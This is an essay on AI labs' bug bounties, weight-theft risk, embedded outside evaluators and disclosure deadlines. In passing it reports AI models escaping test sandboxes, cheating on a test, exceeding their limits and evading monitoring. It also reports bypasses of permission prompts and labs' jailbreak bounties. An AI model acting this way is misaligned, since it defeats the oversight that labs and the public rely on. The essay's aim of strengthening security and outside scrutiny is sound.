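In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) closed its older disclosure programme to new reports and directed researchers to its public bug bounty. OpenAI has run a security bounty since April 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that it had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026. The top reward is $100,000, according to DIGIT.

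OpenAI (2026) added a safety bounty on March 25 for problems that could cause real harm but don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. It pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Google's bounty for its AI products pays up to $20,000, also according to SecurityWeek.

| Programme | What it covers | What it leaves out | Published reward |
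|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic bug bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code, with a working proof | Jailbreaks and model content, dependency hijacking, insider compromises | $100, at its discretion, if a third party makes the fix |
| OpenAI security bounty | Access beyond a user's permissions; code that runs outside the sandbox | Code that runs inside the sandbox | Up to $100,000 |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, flaws in connectors to other services | Jailbreaks; hijacks that work less than half the time | Up to $7,500 |
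| Google AI bounty | Theft of model parameters, leaks of private data, changes to a victim's account | Problems with a model's content | Up to $20,000 |

Microsoft and Meta also encourage reports about AI. Microsoft had revised its AI terms more often than any other company in the survey by Piao and colleagues, mainly to refine how it grades and prices reports. It also publishes a separate severity table for AI systems. Meta lists the factors that reduce a payment, such as when a flaw gives only limited internal access.

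**Sandboxes.** ChatGPT can write and run Python code in a sandbox, so running code there is expected behavior. *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* (Willison, November 2024) quotes OpenAI's rule that a researcher who claims to have escaped the sandbox must include output showing that the code ran outside it. The rule is sensible because it gives honest researchers a quick test before they write to OpenAI and lets OpenAI's staff dismiss a mistaken report at a glance.

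A bounty's scope can cause trouble when a vendor also uses it to decide which flaws to fix. On February 24, 2026, the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers and passes them to vendors, reported a flaw in the sandbox of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By April 6, OpenAI had reproduced the behaviour. A week later it rejected the report as outside the scope of its bounty, adding that the flaw was not in the default Codex product. The Zero Day Initiative replied that it wanted no reward and asked when a fix would come. Four days after that, it gave notice that it would publish. Vendors should say separately whether they will pay for a report and whether they will fix the flaw.

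OpenAI's safety bounty pays when an attacker's text can hijack someone's agent and make it leak data or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. This threshold excludes flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in five, which would still be serious for a product with millions of users.

In its policy of May 7, 2026, Anthropic said it was working on a general fix for ways to bypass the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, and would probably close new reports of bypasses as duplicates. If a user has let the agent edit files without asking, and other software on the computer then runs those files, Anthropic considers the user responsible. Features in preview or beta count as "non-core" for their first month. A lab might understandably not want to pay full price for flaws in unfinished work, but during that month nobody else has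 checked the feature.

**Suppliers' software.** Anthropic accepts reports that lead a third party to fix a flaw, and will reward them "at our discretion with a $100 bounty". It excludes dependency hijacking, in which an attacker takes over a component that other software relies on. It also excludes widely publicised zero-days until a patch has been out for 30 days.

Labs have fair reasons to pay little for flaws in suppliers' components. The supplier made the mistake and earns money from the product, so perhaps it should pay. A lab that paid in full for every such flaw would also attract people who scan popular packages and send the same finding to every company that uses them.

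But some suppliers are volunteer projects with no money for rewards. Others will set rewards by how much a flaw matters to their average customer, not to a lab. OpenAI's models escaped through this kind of software. A lab could deal with the mass scanners by paying only when a researcher shows that the flaw breaks the lab's own isolation. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft has extended its bounty to third-party code, so Microsoft, at least, seems to think such payments are workable.

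AI labs themselves find flaws in their suppliers' products, largely without the incentive of rewards. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers flaws the company finds while using other people's software, and OpenAI generally does not take part in bounties when it reports them.

Anthropic says it will "fully support researchers' right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities they discover", but it asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw to the public or any third party until it gives written permission. According to BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, an earlier version of OpenAI's rules required researchers to keep details confidential until OpenAI authorised disclosure, typically within 90 days.

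Anthropic adds that it will never try to stop anyone from reporting similar vulnerabilities in other organisations' services. This promise is valuable, but it seems to conflict with the ban on telling third parties. Suppose a researcher finds that a supplier's program lets code escape Anthropic's sandbox, and suspects that a rival lab uses the same program. The promise seems to allow the researcher to tell the rival, but the ban seems to forbid it until Anthropic agrees.

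OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered large rewards for jailbreaks, though in separate programmes. OpenAI's private biology bounty offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats every safeguard in a set. That is more than six times what its safety bounty pays for a hijacked agent, which may reflect how much harm OpenAI expects from each. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a filter against questions about weapons. These bounties show that labs can offer large rewards for finding a narrow, well-defined failure when they want to know about it. An escape from a test sandbox would be just as easy to define.

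### The flood of AI-written reports

Chatbots change the sums in the earlier example because they make plausible vulnerability reports quick to write. Someone using one might spend ten minutes on each report. If the average reward is $1,150 and one report in a hundred earns it, the expected pay is $11.50 a report, or $69 an hour, compared with $25 for the careful researcher. The company has to read 99 worthless reports for each one it pays for.

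Something similar happened to curl, an open-source project whose software transfers data over the internet and has perhaps thirty billion installations. The project opened its bounty in April 2019, confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000, which gives the average reward of about $1,150 used above. In earlier years more than 15% of reports were real, but the share fell below 5% in 2025, as curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

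According to LWN, Stenberg had first tried milder measures. A form asked reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned users, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports in the hope of removing the incentive to invent them.

The number of reports dropped sharply at first, then rose again, and the reports were good. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), curl was receiving about twice as many as in 2025. Nearly all showed signs of AI help, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, as in the years before the flood. Maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

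The end of the bounty is too simple an explanation, because AI tools improved over the same months and curl changed its reporting platform twice. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no comparable rise in reports in 2025, so rewards alone do not cause a flood of reports. But curl's experience shows how little some finders care about money. By November it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly all after it stopped paying, compared with 87 in almost seven years of bounties. This makes the low elasticity that Sridhar and Ng measured seem less surprising.

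Good reports were exhausting too. By May, more than one arrived each day, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on them. In July, the project accepted no vulnerability reports. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) records that nothing went visibly wrong, although Stenberg could not yet say whether attackers had benefited.

Reports kept coming in the autumn, and more than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity. From October 26, curl asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone could help assess and fix them. *Scrutinize our assessments* explains how outsiders can take part. Stenberg accepts that the change gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws.

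Larger organisations are struggling too. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reports that HackerOne paused the programme, which had funded curl's rewards, because AI had sped up reporting beyond what projects could handle. Google has temporarily stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty. It has also cut some individual Chrome rewards, although it expects to pay more in total in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025, according to SecurityWeek.

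Google's position on AI-generated bug reports is less strict than some news coverage suggests. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported that one Google programme would no longer accept them, but the Google statement it quotes asks only for better proof. For Chrome, Google now prefers a short report containing "only a reproducer and the necessary artifacts", as quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. A reproducer is a small program or file that makes the flaw appear. Anthropic similarly requires a working proof of concept with every report, and it may close AI-written reports that are theoretical or mistaken.

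These rules are better than a ban because a company can test a report by running its reproducer, but can't reliably tell who wrote it, as curl discovered.

### How AI helps honest finders

In September 2026 Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. Tong had found it with OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for checking important open-source projects. It was the first flaw the project had rated high severity since October 2023. Stenberg praised the report, and curl brought its next release forward by two weeks. The flaw had gone undetected through years of paid bounties and constant testing.

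Most of what such tools find is far less important. After curl enrolled in OSS Scanner, it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email on November 5. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and the last report's suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. The scanner therefore found real bugs in 41 of 45 cases, but wrongly labelled most of them as vulnerabilities. Stenberg has said that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

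Developers can also run these tools before anyone else does. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic, commented under *High-Quality Chaos* that the project now had a chance to find its flaws before researchers and attackers did. The developer expected a long backlog of old bugs first, then fewer reports and fewer urgent releases. OpenAI's models found several unknown flaws in Artifactory within weeks while trying to cheat on a test. A lab that used such a model to search its own sandbox software for flaws could probably learn more in a week than it would from running a modest bounty for a year.

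If an AI tool cuts the work in the earlier example from 60 hours to six, the researcher's expected pay rises from $25 to $250 an hour. But everyone else has the same tool, so the chance of being first may drop from 50% to, say, 10%, which lowers the expected pay to $50 an hour. Duplicate reports also increase, and whoever receives them has to spend time on each one.

A bounty pays for finding flaws, which AI is making easier. People still have to confirm the flaws, write repairs and release new versions, and small projects have very few people to do this. Before curl's July break, its maintainers promised to keep supporting paying customers. Stenberg thought this might persuade some worried companies to buy support contracts, but none did. An AI lab that depends on a small supplier's code may improve its security more by paying for a maintainer's time than by offering larger bounties.

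## How can flaws in weight security and internal systems be found when outsiders cannot see them?

Bounty hunters and AI scanners can find flaws only in systems they can access. Anyone can download curl or sign up for ChatGPT, but only people a lab lets in can inspect the storage that holds its unreleased models or the sandbox where it tests them. The lab usually has a say in what those people publish.

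### Why weight theft is a hard case

A lab that repairs its storage after someone has copied its best model gains much less than it would from most late security fixes. A late patch for a web server still protects companies that attackers have not yet entered, but a lab cannot recall a stolen model. The thief can run the copy for years, train away its safeguards and pass it on. The lab may not know that the copy exists, because the original files are still in place.

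Bug bounties can do little to find flaws in weight security and internal systems because their rules, with good reason, forbid researchers to take data. Stealing weights takes several steps, and a researcher who completed them all would have committed the theft. An honest researcher therefore stops at the first flaw. The lab's staff then have to guess whether the remaining defenses would have held, and they have some incentive to guess that they would.

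Publication also does less good than usual. JFrog's customers can update their software after an advisory about Artifactory, but a lab's customers have nothing to update when the flaw is in the lab's private storage. The main reason to publish is to help governments, customers and other labs decide how far to trust the lab's security. If a lab has never reported a theft, it may have excellent defences or may have failed to notice a theft.

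### RAND's security levels

The usual standard for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. The report defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a lab could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the lab could probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
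| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The RAND team thought that reaching level 5 would take help from national security agencies.

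In February 2025 Google DeepMind built the levels into its Frontier Safety Framework, which recommended level 2 for a model that could greatly help someone make a weapon of mass destruction and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its own stricter standard, ASL-3, to a new model. The standard was meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most other thieves, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target Anthropic specifically. Companies that sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to name the attackers they intend to stop, who must include insiders as well as outsiders who don't work for a state.

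These are all aims, and it is hard to prove that a lab has met them. A security level predicts the result of an attack that hasn't happened. RAND doesn't certify labs, so they largely assess themselves, and they publish little that would let anyone check their assessments. The monitoring appendix of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers model weight security in less than a page. Anthropic has cut the number of accounts with standing access, which sounds right, but outsiders can't tell whether the remaining accounts are safe.

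### A theft that outsiders could demonstrate

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered, with permission, the real parameters of one layer of several commercial OpenAI models through the programming interface open to any customer. This cost less than $20 for two of the smaller models. One layer is a small part of a model, and the researchers doubted that anyone could extend the attack directly to the rest. But they admitted that they, like most people in the field, had previously thought such attacks impractical.

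According to the researchers' own account, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they had the idea in 2020 but saw a use for it only in October 2023. They had a working demonstration in November. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, along with several popular services that were not, because a variant of the attack might have worked there. They then waited the standard 90 days. Google changed its interface after that period, OpenAI did so on March 3, 2024, and the researchers published later that month. The changes made the attack much more expensive but did not rule it out. Anthropic had nothing to change, because its interface had never offered the feature the attack needed.

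Because of the ban on taking data, Carlini and colleagues asked OpenAI for permission before the extraction. OpenAI agreed and helped confirm that the extraction had worked, and the researchers then deleted the data. As part of the disclosure agreement, they also left the sizes of two newer models out of the paper.

A lone researcher might have had more trouble getting that permission. Nine of the fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind, a rival lab with the same problem, and one worked at OpenAI. Another group, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, independently found and published a closely related flaw in the same month, so a much longer embargo would have protected little.

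This case went well partly because the flaw was visible from the customer's side. It doesn't show whether an intruder could have copied the whole model from OpenAI's storage.

### Five ways of looking inside

| Method | What it can see | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff red team | Any system its managers allow | The lab | The lab |
| Contracted testers | The models or systems named in the contract | Usually the lab | Usually the lab, through a right of review |
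| The lab's own models | Huge numbers of records and files, if staff supply them | The lab | The lab |
| Decoy weights | Only attempts that reach the decoy | The lab | The lab |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal tools, documents and staff, within an agreed scope | Donors, the lab or both | The evaluator, subject to redaction and sometimes delay |

A staff red team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. It is the only group that can easily test every step of a weight theft, since the lab can let it move real files between real machines. But its reports go to the managers responsible for the systems it criticises, and may not reach anyone else. OpenAI's staff saw agents getting around their limits in May 2026, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about this.

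Colleagues also tend to share blind spots. Early in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security systems and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic's own staff had presumably missed. METR (2026) disclosed in March that Anthropic received a 26-page report and that only some of the employee's colleagues at METR saw a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May.

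**Contracted testers.** Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams use their own methods to test early versions of its models before release. The GPT-5 tests included hacking ability and whether the model would try to deceive the people overseeing it. OpenAI offers to pay the testers and says payment never depends on their results, but it reviews what they publish for confidential material and accuracy.

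These teams test the model and learn little about the systems that hold it. A lab can also hire a security company to attack those systems, which is probably the most practical way to test weight storage before someone tries to steal the weights. But the contract limits which systems the company may test, and the lab normally keeps the report private.

**The lab's own models.** In July, Anthropic searched its test records and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had also been online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found this set in August while collecting material for METR. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, so the evidence had been in the company's records for about seven months.

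Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

No human team could read 9.2 million transcripts, but a model searches only what someone thinks to give it. The fourth incident was found because an outside reader was about to see the files. Relying on Claude to find Claude's misconduct is also a little awkward. An outside evaluator could test the search by hiding invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many Claude finds.

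An AI lab could store decoy weights, a file of random numbers as large as a real model and behind the same controls. No employee would have a reason to copy the file, so any attempt would point to a thief or to an agent exceeding its limits. Security teams have long planted worthless files where a thief will look. In 1987 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, made up documents about missile defence to keep an intruder connected while investigators traced the call. Decoy weights would not detect thieves who went straight to the real model, and the AI lab would have to hide from most of its staff which file was false.

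A decoy could also avoid the problem with bounties. A lab could invite vetted researchers to steal a file of fake weights and pay them well if they succeed. They could then carry out a whole theft without holding anything valuable. The file would have to sit in a separate copy of the storage system, because a route to the fake weights might otherwise lead to the real ones. The test would be somewhat less realistic, because a copy lacks the hurried exceptions and forgotten accounts that build up in a system people use every day. The largest labs' public bounties offer no such target, although Google's accepts reports of ways to steal model parameters.

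### The terms for embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a lab but answers to an outside organisation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR was receiving "employee-like access". The company says it is giving this access because it wants to account for its decisions in public but can't publish all the relevant information, some of which would help criminals or competitors. An evaluator can read that information and report their conclusions to the public.

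According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have desks and company equipment at Anthropic, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one. METR may tell readers that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depends on it. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

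OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR and three other assessors. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against their developers, Transluce builds tools for studying how AI systems behave, and Goodfire studies the inner workings of neural networks. Each assessor works on site within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

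Delaying disclosure of a security flaw is usually better than redacting the details, because the lab gets time to fix the flaw and the public still eventually learns what was wrong. Redaction has no natural end, so it makes sense only for details that would still help an attacker after the fix.

The pilots also differ in length and scope. Six people from Apollo have four months to study whether models try to undermine their own training or oversight, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

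OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers think OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the programme breaks the pledge, but was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily let in credible groups.

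Apollo used its right to complain within three weeks. By December 4 it had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that it might be unable to tell whether the models would act against users or whether safeguards would catch them, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the agreement, but they would not have known about the dispute if Apollo had accepted ordinary confidentiality terms.

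### What METR saw that the public could not

Even modest access can change a reader's view of a lab. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. They had no desks at Anthropic and no access to its tools. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it redacted nothing.

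They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July, but they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities and little to the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

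That last finding matters for isolation because monitoring is supposed to catch an agent that has found a way past its limits. Someone who read only the public report would have trusted monitoring too much. The three reviewers could correct that impression without describing the examples, which would have shown people how to avoid detection.

A second comparison concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The public report said the speed-up was real but had not yet reached a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated one of Anthropic's own indicators at 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but considered it plausible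 that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public version sounded more certain than the private one, though nothing in it was clearly false.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks for its own study of the same question. This time, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

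A similar table would work for security. It could list each flaw's type, severity, and dates of discovery and repair, but omit its location.

### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, for reasons that go beyond money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it.

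Anthropic replies that it chooses evaluators who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. It compares them to bank examiners who work inside the institutions they supervise. METR meets the financial part of this test fairly well. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the eleven weeks, only free use of the company's models. By August 2026, METR had about $71 million in funding commitments from a six-month period, so one lab's displeasure would not bankrupt it.

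The comparison with bank examiners is weaker. An examiner has legal powers and a bank can't make one leave, whereas METR needs the lab's permission to be there. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if the lab doesn't pay it.

METR has been blunt so far. It called one section of Anthropic's report far from adequate while Anthropic held a veto, and two weeks later it told readers that most of its best evidence was missing. Apollo criticised OpenAI in public during its own pilot. This doesn't prove that the evaluators would report something truly damaging, and labs may avoid inviting their harshest critics. But it suggests that access is the more pressing problem, because neither group could make the lab show it more.

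Several labs could share an evaluator, which would make it less dependent on any one of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, received a private report before publication, and approved any non-public information that METR wanted to publish. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in the report. METR had gone further with an earlier Anthropic report in March, when it read the full text and judged the company's redactions against four criteria. Labs could make this check of redactions standard in every review.

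Some people who work for evaluators doubt that expert verdicts are enough. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of OpenAI's July incident, wrote in a personal capacity that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies should therefore publish the evidence so that other researchers can dispute it, instead of asking the public to trust an evaluator's opaque judgement.

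This is persuasive for research on how models behave, but less so for weight security, where the full evidence would show thieves how to steal the weights. Security testers also have better-established methods, and a tester who has carried a decoy out of the building has shown that the protections can be bypassed. The public therefore has more reason to trust an evaluator's conclusions about weight security, and less to gain from seeing the details.

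Yet the new programmes mostly cover subjects other than weight security. OpenAI says its assessors examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and neither Apollo's pilot nor Transluce's covers weight storage. METR's two recent assessments at Anthropic dealt with misalignment and the pace of research. Labs that want outsiders to vouch for their weight security will probably have to invite different people. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the systems they assess, according to EconoTimes.

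Giving more outsiders access adds risk, because a thief may find the evaluator easier to rob than the lab. In March 2026 attackers stole a digital key from METR and used up a large amount of its credit for public models. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. When evaluators work on the lab's premises and equipment, as METR's do at Anthropic, a break-in at their own offices exposes less.

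Anthropic has promised to propose, by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The evaluators would be much more like bank examiners if a government paid them and gave them a legal right of entry.

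## How long should a flaw stay secret while it is being fixed?

Keeping a flaw secret gives the vendor time to fix it before attackers learn of it, but it also takes pressure off the vendor and keeps users from protecting themselves. The evidence favours a fixed deadline over one the vendor chooses. For software that customers install, 90 days still looks defensible despite AI. A 90-day deadline makes little sense for a lab's own test sandbox, where the model running inside may be the next to find the flaw.

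### Publish now, set a deadline or wait for the vendor

In a well-known 2007 essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, security expert Bruce Schneier argued for full disclosure, which means making the details of a flaw public. He argued that users bear most of the harm from a flaw, so a software company treats it mainly as a public-relations problem. When researchers reported flaws privately, companies ignored them and sometimes threatened to sue. When researchers announced only that a flaw existed, companies called it theoretical. Schneier said companies began to fix flaws once researchers published the full details.

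The essay is milder than its title, since Schneier supported giving the vendor a head start, already normal practice by 2007, as long as the vendor knew that full publication would follow. Shostack + Friends' *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006) had made a similar point against one of Schneier's earlier posts, arguing that the threat of publication makes vendors act.

Software companies disagreed. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called publishing flaws "information anarchy" and argued that everyone would be safer if researchers kept the details to themselves. This account comes from his opponent Schneier, in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001). Rich (2007), in *How Full Disclosure is Like Torture*, added that most users lack both the time and the skill to protect themselves, so they still have to wait for the vendor while attackers know about the flaw.

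If that is right, the vendor should choose the date, since only the vendor knows when a fix will be ready. China has written part of this view into law. Since 2021 it has forbidden researchers to publish details before a fix is available, as Mosk (2026) notes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* Anthropic's bounty terms also leave the date to the vendor, by requiring researchers to get written permission before they disclose anything.

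For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose when to disclose flaws, and they were disappointed with the results. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed, according to Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding zero-days in its own and other companies' products. The team now sets a deadline and publishes the flaw when it expires, whether or not a fix exists. It reasons that a slow fix is harmless only if nobody else knows about the flaw, and it had growing evidence that attackers were finding the same flaws as Google's researchers.

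Much of this disagreement is about whether vendors fix flaws quickly without outside pressure and how often a second person finds the same flaw. People can measure both, at least roughly.

### Three deadlines in force

Three of the best-known organisations that report flaws to vendors keep those flaws secret for quite different periods, according to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Project Zero's published answers and the Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy*.

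| | CERT/CC | Google Project Zero | Zero Day Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard period | 45 days from the first report | 90 days from the report to the vendor | 120 days if the vendor responds |
| Reasons for more time | Changes to a standard or to core parts of an operating system | Up to 14 days if the vendor commits to a fix within them | Rare, at its own discretion |
| Reasons for less time | Active attacks or an especially serious threat | 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw | 30 to 90 days if an earlier patch was faulty |
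| What it publishes if no fix exists | A note, with the vendor's statement if there is one | The full technical report | A limited advisory with ways to reduce the risk |

CERT/CC considers 45 days tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter period would help. The Zero Day Initiative has the longest wait, at 120 days, and publishes the least afterwards, but it may send protective filters to its parent company's customers on the day it notifies the vendor. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also sets 120 days and allows the company to give its customers the details early. Paying customers may therefore have some protection during the embargo that everyone else lacks.

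If a vendor releases a fix within 90 days, Project Zero waits 30 days after the release before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it. Details of a flaw fixed on day 20 appear on day 50, and details of one fixed on day 89 appear on day 119. If the vendor misses the deadline and hasn't promised a fix within the next two weeks, Project Zero publishes on day 90, while users are still exposed. If the vendor refuses to fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes immediately, reasoning that a vendor who sees no security problem has no reason to keep the details secret.

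Vendors mostly meet Project Zero's deadline. Of the 1,927 flaws it counted under that deadline from February 2015 to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the following two weeks. The team published the remaining 60 while they were still unfixed. It has made ten exceptions in its history, the longest of them 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, a family of flaws in computer processors.

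These figures probably slightly overstate how much deadlines speed up fixes. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors handle its reports before others that have no deadline, so part of the speed may come from making other finders wait longer. If every report had a deadline, having one would no longer give a report priority. The share of flaws fixed within 90 days has also stayed about the same since early 2015, when Google (2015) put it at 85% of the 154 Project Zero flaws that vendors had fixed by then.

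Vendors seem to pace their fixes by the deadline they are given. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, never far below the 120-day limit. The comparison with Project Zero is loose because the two organisations report flaws in different products, but it gives no reason to think that vendors would finish early if they had longer.

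### Announcing that a report exists

In July 2025 Google Project Zero began a trial called Reporting Transparency. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor's name, the product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details. The trial was still running in November 2026, when the *Reporting Transparency* page listed flaws reported to Apple on October 30 with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

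Willis (2025), who announced the trial for the team, wanted to shorten what he called the upstream patch gap. For example, a chip maker may have fixed its driver before the phone makers that use it have added the fix to their own updates. An early notice prompts the phone makers to ask the chip maker about the coming fix. AI labs depend on the suppliers of their sandbox software in the same way. If OpenAI had followed this practice after its report of July 6, Artifactory's other users would have known by about July 13 that JFrog was working on a flaw. They instead learned of it on July 27.

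Schneier's history suggests that vendors can dismiss an announcement without details. This one is harder to dismiss because it gives a date when the details will appear.

Attackers also learn where to look from a notice that someone has reported a flaw in a given product. Project Zero argues that the notice is of no real use to them because any complex program has flaws. That was a safer assumption when searching a product took a skilled person weeks. A model can now search a single named component cheaply, and some of the labs' isolation programs are fairly small. No published evidence shows that attackers have used the notices in this way.

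In a comment on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), Ian McKellar pointed out that Google benefits when it reduces confidence in a competitor's product, and that Project Zero's credibility depends on treating Google's own products the same way. By McKellar's count, half of the flaws listed at the time were in Google's products. AI labs that announce flaws in each other's coding agents will also be suspected of trying to hurt competitors, and applying one fixed rule to every vendor is a good answer to that suspicion.

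### What economists found about deadlines

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, built a mathematical model of the best deadline. In the model, a public body chooses how long to protect the vendor from publication, and the vendor then chooses when to release its patch. A later patch costs less to develop but leaves customers open to attack for longer. The vendor pays the full development cost but bears only part of its customers' losses, so it typically releases the patch later than is best for society.

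Some invented figures show how a deadline changes the vendor's choice. Suppose each week of delay saves the vendor $40,000 in development costs and costs its customers $100,000 in expected losses, for a net loss to society of $60,000. If the vendor bears only a fifth of its customers' losses, delay costs it $20,000 a week, which is less than it saves, so it waits. If publication at the deadline would triple the losses to $300,000 a week, the vendor's share would rise to $60,000, which is more than it saves, so it hurries to release the patch before the details come out.

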